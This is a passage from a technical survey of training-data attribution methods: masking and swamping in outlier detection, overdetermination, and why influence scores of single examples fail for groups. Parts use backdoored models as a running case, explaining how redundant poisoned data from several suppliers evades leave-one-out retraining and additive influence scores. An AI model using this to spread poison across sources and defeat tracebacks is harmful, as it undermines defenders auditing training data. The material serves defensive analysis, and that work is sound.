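*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. As two neighbouring points move far away from the rest of the data together, the sum of the effects of removing each one alone shrinks to zero, whatever value the effect of removing both approaches. In a less extreme simulated case, 1,000 points slope downwards and ten more lie in a distant cluster. A line fitted to all the data has a slope of 0.52, and a line fitted without the cluster has a slope of −0.99. Two methods that score points one at a time each selected a mixture of cluster points and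 ordinary points, and removing them left the slope positive. Methods that rescored the data after every removal selected exactly the ten cluster points.

Huang and colleagues call this masking, and they say Hu and colleagues split it into amplification and cancellation. In the definitions above, masking refers only to how examples look under a score, because a fault can have an amplified effect and still be easy to spot.

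### Faults that hide, and sound points that look faulty

The simplest way to look for bad points is by their residuals, the vertical gaps between the points and the fitted line. With two faulty points at (2,0), the line runs 0.67 below each sound point and 0.67 above each faulty one. The sound points had residuals of zero before the faulty ones were added, but now they look just as bad, an effect called swamping.

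Moving both faulty points to (3,0) makes the problem worse. The slope falls to 4/22, or 0.18, so the sound points have residuals of 0.82 and the faulty ones only 0.55. Someone who sorted the points by residual, largest first, would inspect all four sound points before reaching a faulty one. Checking how the slope changes when each point is deleted works better here, because deleting a faulty point raises the slope by 0.13, while deleting a sound one lowers it by 0.04.

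A more careful test compares each point with a line fitted to the other points. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, give the usual score, the externally studentized residual. For a line through the origin it is

$$t_i=\frac{y_i-x_i\,b_{(i)}}{s_{(i)}\sqrt{1+x_i^2/\sum_{j\ne i}x_j^2}},$$

where $b_{(i)}$ is the slope without point $i$ and $s_{(i)}$ is the typical size of the other points' residuals. They cite 2.5 as a reasonable threshold for suspicion.

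The two faulty points at (2,0) mask each other. For either one, the other five points give a slope of 0.5 and predict a value of 1, so the error is −1. The second copy also inflates $s_{(i)}$ to 0.71, so the score is −1.15, well inside the threshold. If one copy is removed, the remaining one is compared with four points that lie exactly on a line, so $s_{(i)}$ is zero and the score is infinite. With a little noise in the sound points, the score would be finite but very large.

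She and Owen describe two ways the remaining outliers can hide the one being tested. They can pull the fitted line towards it, which shrinks its error, or they can make the data look so noisy that its error no longer stands out.

### Faults that offset each other

With faulty points at (2,0) and (2,4), the slope is exactly 1, the same as when the model is fitted to the sound data alone. Deleting only (2,0) raises the slope to 1.5, and deleting only (2,4) lowers it to 0.5, so repairing either fault alone makes the model worse.

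A road-sign model might be trained on data from two suppliers, one of which labelled blurred stop signs "speed limit" while the other labelled blurred speed limit signs "stop". The two errors could roughly balance, and correcting only one supplier's labels would bias the model towards the other supplier's error. An engineer who tests repairs one at a time would see worse results and undo a correct repair.

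Faults that cancel in the slope can still show up in the residuals. In the six-point example, the studentized residuals of the two faulty points are −3.46 and 3.46, both beyond the threshold, while those of the sound points are zero. But a traceback starts from a failure, and the slope shows none until someone removes one of the faults.

Hu and colleagues define cancellation more broadly, as any case in which removing a set of examples has less effect than removing some part of it. This includes a strong fault paired with a weak one that opposes it, even though removing both may still have a large effect. The broader definition matters when engineers choose which examples to delete by their individual scores, because deleting two examples that each help when deleted alone can help less than deleting just one of them.

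### Two suppliers, each with enough poison

Suppose a backdoor appears whenever the training data contain at least 50 poisoned examples, and two suppliers deliver 80 each. If the company removes either supplier's data and retrains, 80 poisoned examples remain and the model still fails, so leave-one-out retraining attributes the failure to neither supplier. Removing a single poisoned example doesn't eliminate the backdoor either, since 159 remain. Even if the company ranked all the poisoned examples first and deleted them in order, the backdoor would persist until it had deleted 111.

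The result depends on how much each supplier delivers. If they deliver 80 and 30, removing the larger delivery ends the failure and removing the smaller one does not, so leave-one-out attributes the failure to one supplier. If they deliver 40 each, removing either delivery ends it. Leave-one-out then attributes the whole failure to each supplier, and the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. This is the reverse of amplification, and it is better for an investigator, who at least finds both suppliers.

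Real backdoors don't necessarily have such a sharp threshold. But the result was broadly similar in the BadNet experiment that Li and colleagues cite, where the backdoor remained after half the poisoned data was removed.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call redundant causation overdetermination. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard counterexample in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so when the throws are tested one at a time, neither seems to have caused anything. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same counterfactual test to training data, so it also misses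 redundant causes.

In response to the objection that such cases are contrived, Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, even though simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life. A layer contains many neurons that act at once, some with similar effects, and engineers can often delete much of a network or train a smaller one to imitate it without losing much performance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also argues that overdetermination is widespread in neural networks, citing the "hydra effect", in which researchers disable part of a network and other parts compensate, so the network's behaviour does not change.

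A second objection is that effects in a network come in degrees, so even a redundant cause should have some effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only effects above a chosen size and so treat smaller ones as zero. Such a cut-off would exclude the points at (10,0), since each has a single effect of 0.02.

Mueller also points out that several causes in a network usually add up, so each remains detectable, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. All of this evidence concerns the parts of a trained network, and redundant neurons do not imply redundant training data. The argument for training data needs other support, such as the fact that an attacker can create redundancy on purpose, as with the copied poison that Rose and colleagues analysed. It is harder to say how often redundancy arises by accident.

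In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Only Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but stopping her would not have saved it. Something similar could happen if a model trained on one supplier's stickered pictures before another's. The model would already answer "speed limit" for pictures with a sticker by the time it reached the later ones. Its loss on them would be close to zero, so they would hardly change the model. TracIn, which adds up the changes during training, would assign nearly all the influence to the earlier supplier, even though the later pictures alone would have planted the same backdoor. This is a deduction from the TracIn formula, not an experimental result.

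Mueller recommends testing components both by switching them off when they are active and by switching them on when they are not. For training data, switching on means adding a suspect batch to data known to be clean. Testing both ways matters when three suppliers each deliver 80 poisoned examples. The failure persists when any one or two suppliers' data is removed, but adding any one supplier's data to a clean set produces it. But the company needs a clean set to run this second test.

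### How statisticians met the problem

Statisticians ran into masking and swamping when they tried to find several outliers in one dataset. By the 1970s, cheap computing had made it easy to fit large regressions without looking at the data. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, thought researchers had lost a valuable closeness to their data since the days of the desk calculator. To restore it, they proposed using the computer to delete rows of data and see how the results changed. They warned that large errors often leave only modest residuals, because least squares gives heavy weight to extreme values. They also suggested deleting groups of points as well as single ones.

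Deleting single points became the standard approach, but its weakness was soon well known. Imon (2008) writes in *Diagnostic Robust Approach of Outlier Detection in Regression* that the usual diagnostics succeed only if the data contain a single outlier. Huang and colleagues trace the discussion of masking to Hampel in 1974. In 1980 Belsley and colleagues proposed removing influential points step by step. Gray and Ling (1984) used the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix, the table whose diagonal contains the leverages, to look for groups of points that act together. Lawrance showed in 1995 that masking can distort Cook's distance, a popular measure of a single point's influence. Lawrance and, earlier, Chatterjee and Hadi found that how strongly two points mask each other depends on their residuals, their leverages and the off-diagonal entry that links them.

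*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) reviews three kinds of test for outliers in a single list of numbers. One of them, the block test, checks whether the $r$ largest values are outliers as a group. It works well if $r$ is right. If $r$ is too small, the outliers left out of the block can mask the others, and if $r$ is too large, the test can also label ordinary values as outliers.

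An inward test starts with the largest value, removes it if it looks extreme, and goes on to the next. Suppose the data are ten 1s and one 10, and the test flags any value that makes up more than 40% of the total. The 10 makes up half of the total, so the test flags it. If a second 10 is added, each 10 makes up only a third of the total, so the test stops without flagging either.

An outward test first sets the largest value aside and tests the second largest. That value now makes up half of the remaining total, so both are classed as outliers. The outward test needs a maximum number of outliers fixed in advance, and it loses power because it involves several tests and the false-alarm rate in each has to be limited. Wheatley and Sornette show that a small change makes the inward test about as powerful. The modified test compares each suspected outlier with a total that excludes the largest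 few values, so outliers cannot inflate that total.

The same idea underlies robust regression, which fits a line that a minority of bad points cannot move far. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes how the residuals from this fit then reveal the outliers. One method, least trimmed squares, fits a line to whichever majority of the points gives the smallest squared residuals and ignores the rest. With two faulty points at (2,0) and the majority set to four points, it gives a slope of 1, because that line passes exactly through the four sound points. The faulty points then have residuals of −2 and the sound ones have residuals of zero, so neither masking nor swamping occurs. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) gives a simulated example in which both effects occur with ordinary regression but not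 with a robust fit.

A method designed to resist outliers can still flag the wrong points. Yiyuan She and Art Owen tested this on an artificial dataset of 75 points published by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass in 1984. Points 1 to 10 are outliers, while points 11 to 14 have unusual inputs but are sound. She and Owen gave every point its own adjustable error term and penalised the total size of these terms so that most would be zero. This method flagged points 11 to 14 and missed all ten outliers, and no setting of the penalty could avoid flagging the sound points. They then replaced a step that shrinks every error term with one that either keeps a term whole or sets it to zero. The revised method flagged exactly the ten outliers.

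Robust regression is hard to apply to deep learning. Yiyuan She and Art Owen note that the computation highly robust methods need typically grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and that most published examples had ten or fewer variables. A large network can also fit almost all of its training examples, including those with wrong labels, which leaves few large residuals to inspect.

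### A test with a thousand variables

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, tested a remedy for data with more variables than observations, where ordinary least squares does not work. They began with an existing leave-one-out measure. For each observation, it is the squared change in each variable's correlation with the response when that observation is left out, averaged over all the variables.

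The MIP procedure measures each observation's influence in many random subsets of half the data and records the largest and smallest values. An influential point masked by others should stand out in a subset that happens to contain few of them, so its maximum should be large. A swamped point, which looks influential only because of other points, should have a small minimum because it looks harmless in such a subset. MIP first discards points with large minima, then uses the maxima to select a clean set containing at least half of the data, and finally tests each remaining point against that set.

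Each simulated dataset had 100 observations and 1,000 variables, and the researchers replaced ten of the observations with planted ones. They produced masking by planting near-copies of a single extreme observation, and swamping by planting points that had shifted inputs and followed a different relationship. A parameter $\mu$ set the strength of the contamination. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, with 100 random subsets for MIP.

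| Test | $\mu$ | Leave-one-out: planted points found | Leave-one-out: sound points flagged | MIP: planted points found | MIP: sound points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 4 | 4% | 6.7% | 78% | 0.3% |
| Masking | 7 | 50% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Swamping | 4 | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Swamping | 7 | 100% | 50.2% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Swamping | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the swamping test, leave-one-out found every planted point at every contamination strength, but its results got worse as the contamination grew stronger. At the highest strength, it also flagged every sound point. A regression on all the data at that strength identified 0.4% of the variables that mattered, compared with 96% after the researchers removed the points that MIP had flagged.

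A method that handles masking well can still do poorly on swamping. In the masking test, She and Owen's method found at least 90% of the planted points, although it also flagged between 9% and 16% of the sound ones. In the swamping test, it found between 2% and 38% of the planted points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested leave-one-out and MIP on real gene activity measurements from 120 animals. They removed the points each method had already flagged, then added ten near-copies of one ordinary observation. Both methods found all ten, but leave-one-out also flagged 58.5% of the other observations, compared with 0.8% for MIP.

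These results favour testing points against many subsets, but that would take much longer for a neural network, because each subset of its training data would need its own training run. Here, each subset only requires recomputing correlations, which takes little time. A random half of the data misses all the planted points only about once in a thousand draws, so most of the subsets MIP uses contain a few of them. This may be why tripling the number of subsets raised detection in the weakest masking test from 78% to 86%.

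Barry, Bhagwat and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile*, say that MIP has little power to detect influential observations, and they cite work by Wang and colleagues that found MIP ineffective against swamping. They propose a procedure that still uses the minimum and maximum over random subsets but with a different measure of correlation, which treats high and low values asymmetrically.

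## Why influence scores of single examples do not add up

Retraining on many subsets takes a lot of compute, so engineers usually estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual influence scores. Once those scores exist, adding them takes almost no compute. But the sum can be far smaller than the group's actual effect, even when every score is accurate.

### Where the sum comes from

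To delete a group $S$, imagine lowering the weight of all its members together, and let $t$ be the fraction of their weight that is gone. The influence function finds how fast the query's loss changes at $t=0$, when the whole group is still in the data, and assumes that this rate holds until $t=1$. At $t=0$ the rate for the group is exactly the sum of the rates for its members, so the estimated group effect is

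$$\widehat\Delta(S)=\frac1n\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}g_z=\sum_{z\in S}\frac1n\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z .$$

Every term in the sum uses the same inverse Hessian, which describes the full dataset. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining.

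In the regression with two faulty points at (2,0), the slope of the line is $4/(12-8t)$ after a fraction $t$ of their weight is removed. Removing the first half of the weight raises the slope from 0.33 to 0.50, and removing the second half raises it from 0.50 to 1. The influence function uses only the initial rate of change, so it predicts an increase of 0.22, while the true increase is 0.67. More accurate scores for single points would still add up to too little, because the exact effects of deleting each point alone sum to only 0.33.

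### Two kinds of curvature

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, split the error into parts with the help of a better approximation, the Newton step. It estimates the shift in the parameters from the curvature of the data that remain after the deletion:

$$\delta_S=\frac1n\,(H-H_S)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}g_z,\qquad H_S=\frac1n\sum_{z\in S}\nabla^2_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

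The additive estimate uses $H^{-1}$ in place of $(H-H_S)^{-1}$, so it ignores that removing the group reduces the curvature and lets the parameters move further. In the regression, removing the two faulty points cuts the curvature to a third, so the slope moves three times as far as the additive estimate predicts. The Newton step gives exactly 0.67. Koh and colleagues prove that the Newton step is always exact when the training loss is quadratic, as it is here.

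The second part of the error comes from the query. Its loss is usually a curve, and the influence function replaces that curve with a straight line. A closer approximation adds a term with $H_q$, the Hessian of the query's loss:

$$L(q,\hat\theta+\delta_S)-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx g_q^{\top}\delta_S+\tfrac12\,\delta_S^{\top}H_q\,\delta_S .$$

Suppose the query in the regression is the point (1,1), with loss $\frac12(b-1)^2$. Removing both faulty points changes this loss by −0.222. The table lists the change predicted by each combination of approximations.

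| Estimated shift in the slope | Query's loss treated as a straight line | Query's curvature included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (additive) | −0.148 | −0.123 |
| 0.67 (Newton step) | −0.444 | −0.222 |

The two errors partly offset each other. Correcting only the parameter shift turns an underestimate into an overestimate, and correcting only for the query's curvature makes the underestimate worse.

### Good rankings despite large errors

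Koh and colleagues also measured how well the additive estimate works on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. The training sets had 1,800 to 55,000 examples. From each training set they built 1,700 groups, containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group.

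They tried to make the estimate fail by choosing groups whose members were expected to act together. Some groups shared similar values of one feature, some were clusters of similar inputs or gradients, and some came from a single class. Others contained examples that all had a large influence on the same test example in the same direction. Random groups were included for comparison.

The predicted effects were often far from the true ones, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99. This held for effects on the model's output for a test example, its loss on that example, and its loss on the removed examples.

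Most predictions were also too small, but there were exceptions among groups whose removal lowers the loss on the test example. When an engineer measures a failure against the correct label, the groups of faulty training examples are of this kind, so the additive estimate is not a safe lower bound on how much a repair will help.

The rankings were also accurate for groups that arose naturally. In the text about chemicals and diseases, people had written rules to label the examples, and the predicted and true effects of removing each rule's examples had a rank correlation of 1. In this dataset, rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but rules with more accurate labels did not.

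The other natural groups came from MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs partly written by crowdworkers. When the examples were grouped by crowdworker, rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The most prolific crowdworker contributed 35,000 examples, and retraining without them made overall performance worse, as estimated.

### When the ranking fails

In theory, the rankings could have been much worse. For a group of $c$ identical copies of one example, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton step for the model's output on a query equals

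$$\frac{\text{additive estimate}}{1-c\,h},$$

where $h$ is the leverage of one copy. Suppose $h$ is 0.009 and there are 100 copies. The influence score of each copy is then within 1% of its leave-one-out effect, but the sum of the scores is only a tenth of the group effect. Checking influence scores against single retraining runs would not expose this problem.

$ch$ can vary a great deal between groups, so the estimates can be too small by different factors and their order can be wrong. $ch$ is close to 1 when few other examples constrain the model in the direction of the copies, which is likely for a trigger that appears only in poisoned data.

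This can reverse a ranking, as in the two-variable model $y=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. Each training point has one nonzero variable. For each variable, there are four sound points where it equals 1 and $y=1$. Fault $A$ adds two points with $x_1=2$ and $y=0$, and fault $B$ adds two points with $x_2=10$ and $y=0$. The query is the model's prediction when both variables are 1. The additive estimate is 0.22 for $A$ and 0.02 for $B$, so $A$ looks about ten times as important. But when the model is retrained, removing $A$ raises the prediction by 0.67 and removing $B$ raises it by 0.98.

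The additive estimate can be even less accurate for groups of different examples. Removing such a group can reduce the curvature much more in some directions than in others, which changes the direction of the parameter shift as well as its length. Koh and colleagues show that, in general, there is some query for which the additive estimate is zero but the Newton step predicts a large effect. On synthetic data, they also found groups for which the two estimates had opposite signs. They left open why the additive estimate works so much better on real datasets than the theory guarantees, and whether the same would hold for neural networks.

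### Correcting the parameter shift

The Newton step corrects for the changed curvature, but it needs a new matrix inversion for every group. A cheaper approach expands the inverse as a series:

$$(H-H_S)^{-1}=H^{-1}+H^{-1}H_SH^{-1}+H^{-1}H_SH^{-1}H_SH^{-1}+\cdots$$

The first term gives the additive estimate. The second multiplies the curvature of each removed example by the gradient of every other removed example, so it captures effects between pairs. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) keeps a version of these two terms. It also shifts the weight of the removed examples onto the remaining ones, so that the total weight stays constant. For the two points at (2,0), its formula gives 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50, which is closer to 0.67 than the additive estimate of 0.22.

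Tests of the corrected estimate used logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST, with between 1.6% and 60% of the training examples removed. With half of the MNIST examples removed, the correction improved the correlation between estimated and true effects by over 55%. The gain was slight for small random groups but at least 15% for groups drawn from a single class, even small ones, because such groups push the model in one direction. In a small neural network, neither the additive nor the corrected estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

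In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a correction that still allows scores to be added. They compute a Newton step for each example separately and add the results. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing each example's influence by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage.

They compared the methods on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled scores predicted the effects of removal much better than the plain ones in almost every case. The difference was largest when the model had about as many parameters as training examples, or more, because a single example can then account for much of the curvature in some direction.

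These results also suggest an answer to the question that Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples in a dataset have similar leverages, rescaling multiplies all their scores by nearly the same number, so the plain scores are too small but in the right order. Rubinstein and Hopkins found an exception in a cat-versus-dog classification task. There, the relationship between estimated and true effects depended on how the groups were chosen, and the plain scores ranked the groups wrongly.

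Rescaling fixes the error in each single score, but not the error from removing examples together. For the two points at (2,0), the rescaled scores add up to only 0.33, the sum of the two exact leave-one-out effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate stays close to the full Newton step if, among other conditions, the gradients and curvatures of different examples overlap very little. Random examples in many dimensions tend to satisfy this condition, but near-copies of one poisoned example do not. For the two points at (2,0), the theorem covers removing only one of them.

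Rubinstein and Hopkins avoided the difficulty in their test with a fault by using only one faulty image. They mislabelled a test image from a task that separated trucks from automobiles and added it to the training set. The rescaled score predicted the effect of removing this image much better than the plain score did. An attacker who adds many similar images is a harder problem, and they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

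### Correcting for the query's curvature

Heo and colleagues keep the additive estimate of the parameter shift and correct the other error. Write $u_z=H^{-1}g_z$ for the contribution of example $z$ to that shift, so that $\delta_S\approx\frac1n\sum_{z\in S}u_z$. Putting this into the second-order approximation of the query's loss and multiplying out the square gives

$$\widehat\Delta(S)=\frac1n\,g_q^{\top}\sum_{z\in S}u_z+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{a\in S}\sum_{b\in S}\kappa(a,b),\qquad \kappa(a,b)=u_a^{\top}H_q\,u_b .$$

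The first part is the usual sum. The second part, the interaction term, has an entry for every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. When the query's loss curves upwards in every direction, $\kappa(a,b)$ is positive if examples $a$ and $b$ shift the model in similar ways and negative if they shift it in opposite ways.

In logistic regression with two classes, $\kappa$ has a simple closed form. Let $y_a$ be the label of example $a$, either 0 or 1, let $x_a$ be its input, and let $\sigma_a$ be the probability that the model gives to label 1. The gradient of the loss on $a$ is $(\sigma_a-y_a)\,x_a$, so $u_a=(\sigma_a-y_a)\,H^{-1}x_a$ and

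$$\kappa(a,b)=(\sigma_a-y_a)(\sigma_b-y_b)\;x_a^{\top}M\,x_b,\qquad M=H^{-1}H_qH^{-1}.$$

The factor $\sigma_a-y_a$ is negative for examples with label 1 and positive for examples with label 0, so the product of two such factors is positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. The expression $x_a^{\top}Mx_b$ measures how similar the two inputs are in ways that matter to the query. Two similar pictures therefore have a positive interaction if they share a label and a negative one if they don't. Heo and colleagues derive an analogous form for deep classifiers.

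When an engineer deletes faulty examples, a positive interaction can move the estimate further from the true benefit. The two points at (2,0) are identical and faulty. The true benefit of removing both is 0.222, but the additive estimate predicts only 0.148. The interaction term raises the predicted loss after removal, which shrinks the predicted benefit to 0.123. If the engineer instead measures the loss against the model's wrong answer, removal raises the loss, and the interaction term moves the estimate in the right direction.

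The closed form also limits what the term can add when a traceback starts from a single query. In two-class logistic regression, the Hessian of one query's loss is $\sigma_q(1-\sigma_q)\,x_qx_q^{\top}$, so the whole interaction term reduces to

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma_q(1-\sigma_q)\,s^2,\qquad s=\frac1n\,x_q^{\top}\sum_{z\in S}u_z .$$

Here $s$ is the additive estimate of how much the removal changes the model's raw score for the query, before that score is converted to a probability. If two faults push the score in opposite directions and their contributions sum to zero, the interaction term is also zero. The interaction term can add information about the group beyond $s$ only when the target combines several queries, as the average loss on a test set does.

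Heo and colleagues used an average of this kind in their experiments. They tested six pairs of model and dataset: logistic regression on MNIST; small neural networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and two regression datasets; and a larger image network on CIFAR-10. For each pair they built 50 groups, each made up of a random training example and its nearest neighbours, meaning the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Groups had 400 members, or 100 on the smallest dataset. The researchers retrained the model from scratch without each group.

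The additive estimate's rank correlation with the true effects ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder pairs. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest correlation on all six pairs, exceeding the additive estimate's by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results. When Heo and colleagues added it to their own estimate, the correlation changed little or became much worse. They explain that a neural network's retrained parameters need not change smoothly as the weights of its training examples change, while the query's loss does change smoothly with the parameters.

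The additive estimate did much worse here than in Koh and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that their groups varied a hundredfold in size. Larger groups tend to have larger effects, so groups of different sizes are easier to rank. In the newer study, all the groups for each pair were the same size.

The interaction term has also helped choose training data for a language model. From a pool of about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples, Heo and colleagues selected 5% for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the selection. Their method picks one example at a time and penalises candidates that overlap with earlier picks. The table compares it with random selection and with picking the examples that have the best individual influence scores. Results are percentages averaged over five runs.

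| Task | Random | Single influence scores | With interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
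| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 |

Selecting by single scores did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. In a smaller test on MNIST, small selections made this way came from only a few classes, because the examples with the best scores tend to resemble one another. Selecting with the interaction term included did better than random selection on every task, and on five tasks it gave the best result of all six methods. On GSM8K, two methods that look for text similar to the task did better, at about 58%.

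This is good evidence that examples interact in a large model, but it concerns adding useful data. Switching from deleting examples to adding them changes the sign of the first-order term but not of the interaction term, so the interaction term correctly reduces the expected benefit of adding near-duplicates. Deleting duplicated faults is the opposite case, as the regression shows.

### Opposing contributions within a group

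A group can have an additive estimate near zero because none of its members matter, or because large contributions cancel. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. For each member of a group of $m$ examples, the method uses the influence function to estimate where the parameters would be if the group consisted of $m$ copies of that member. The additive estimate for the real group is the average of these $m$ points.

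They prove that finding the additive estimate is the same problem as finding the centroid of the points, meaning the single point with the smallest average divergence from all of them. A Bregman divergence is a generalisation of squared distance, and here it is a squared distance weighted by the model's curvature. A centroid gives no indication of how widely the points are spread, so Choi and colleagues measure the spread separately. For a given query, their measure is half the variance of the members' influence scores:

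$$B(S)=\tfrac12\,\operatorname{Var}_{z\in S}\!\big(g_q^{\top}G^{-1}g_z\big),$$

where $G$ is a damped approximation of the Hessian. Four examples with scores of 5, 5, −5 and −5 have the same sum as four examples with scores of zero, but $B$ is 12.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. A company could use this measure to notice that a supplier's data contained two large labelling errors that offset each other on some query.

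Choi and colleagues also use the spread to improve the estimate. They divide the group into clusters with similar gradients and compute the parameter shift that each cluster contributes. The additive estimate gives every cluster a weight of 1, but they choose the weights jointly, using a formula that accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed. This addresses the same error as the Newton step but requires solving for only a few weights rather than a new shift in every parameter. The method still treats the query's loss as linear.

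They tested it with 100 random groups per setting and 100 queries. The table gives the median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average effect.

| Model and share of data removed | Plain sum | One weight for the whole group | Two clusters, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
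| Small neural network, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Image network, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The plain sum already ranked the groups well, with median rank correlations of at least 0.984, so the improvement is mainly in the size of the predicted effects. Most of the gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from rescaling the whole group. The second weight contributed more than the first only on the photographs of dogs and fish.

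The clusters can differ greatly in size. One MNIST group split into clusters of 5,997 and 3 examples, which had opposite effects on several digits. Across the 100 MNIST groups, omitting the smaller cluster's contribution reduced the median $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.636. A few unusual examples can therefore account for much of the variation in a group's effect. Nobody had planted these examples, and a cluster of similar gradients does not necessarily correspond to a fault.

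The spread is a less reliable sign of error in the plain sum when groups are large. When Choi and colleagues removed 1% of the photographs of dogs and fish, groups with a larger spread usually had a larger error, with a median rank correlation of 0.865. When they removed half of the data, the correlation fell to 0.140. The correlation showed the same decline for the other two models.

Choi and colleagues used the proximal Bregman response function as their reference for the true effects of whole groups, instead of retraining their models. This function is the constrained version of leave-one-out that influence functions approximate in deep networks. It penalises changes in the model's parameters and in its outputs on the training data, so a company that deletes a supplier's data and retrains may get a different result. Random groups are also an easier test than groups of near-identical poisoned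 examples, because the members of a random group rarely all push the model in the same direction.

### Adding up two faults

None of these studies used groups made of distinct faults. The closest cases are the labelling rules and crowdworkers in Koh and colleagues' study, which are sources of data rather than faults, and the single mislabelled image in Rubinstein and Hopkins's. How well the corrections work when two faults act together can therefore only be deduced from the formulas.

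For faults $A$ and $B$, the second term of the series for the parameter shift includes products such as $H^{-1}H_AH^{-1}g_B$, where $g_B$ is the sum of the gradients in $B$. This product is large if $A$ supplied much of the curvature in the direction in which removing $B$ moves the model. It is zero if the two faults affect separate directions, as in the regression with two variables. There, removing both faults raises the prediction by 1.65, exactly the sum of their separate group effects. The additive estimate is still only 0.24, because the scores of single examples do not add up even within each fault.

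Supplier A's wrong labels and supplier B's stickered pictures probably have overlapping effects, since both teach the model the same wrong answer. If so, the effect of removing one fault depends on whether the other is still in the training data.

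## Searching for the set of examples jointly responsible

Estimating a group effect requires a group, and in a traceback nobody knows in advance which examples act together. The engineer has to search for them. The usual way to state the problem is to ask which set of $k$ training examples would change the query's result most if removed:

$$S_k=\arg\max_{|S|=k}\ \Delta(S).$$

Checking every set is impractical even for small datasets. A dataset of 100 examples contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking them all at a millionth of a second each would take about 200 days, and that checking sets of eleven would take about 4.5 years.

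Fitting another line through the origin shows why a shortcut can fail. Four correct points lie at (1,1). One fault adds two "far" points at (3,0), and another adds two "low" points at (1,−2). The fitted slope is 0, and removing all four faulty points restores it to 1.

| Points removed | New slope |
|---|---|
| One low | 2/23 = 0.09 |
| One far, or both far | 0 |
| One low, one far | 2/14 = 0.14 |
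| Both low | 4/22 = 0.18 |
| Both low, one far | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| One low, both far | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| All four | 4/4 = 1 |

The far points lie exactly on the fitted line, so their influence scores are zero and they look harmless. Choosing the three points with the highest individual scores gives both low points and one far point, which raises the slope to 0.31. The best set of three contains both far points and only one low point.

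### Ranking examples one at a time

The simplest search takes up to $k$ examples with the highest positive influence scores. Broderick and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a check on economic studies. In a microcredit trial with over 16,500 households, they found 15 whose removal reversed the sign of the result and made it statistically significant. The method can find small sets that matter, but it has trouble with high-leverage points.

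Huang and colleagues showed that choosing points by influence score can miss an outlier that reverses the slope of a fitted line. Their example has 1,000 points that slope downwards and a single outlier at $x=y=10^6$, which alone changes the slope from about −1 to about 1. The outlier's influence score is the product of a residual and a term related to leverage, and both shrink towards zero as the outlier moves away from the other points. The method therefore chose an ordinary point, and removing it left the slope at 0.999.

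Scores can also fail because of the behaviour the engineer chooses to measure. Hu and colleagues point out that if this behaviour is the training loss, every example has an influence of zero, because the gradient of that loss is zero at its minimum.

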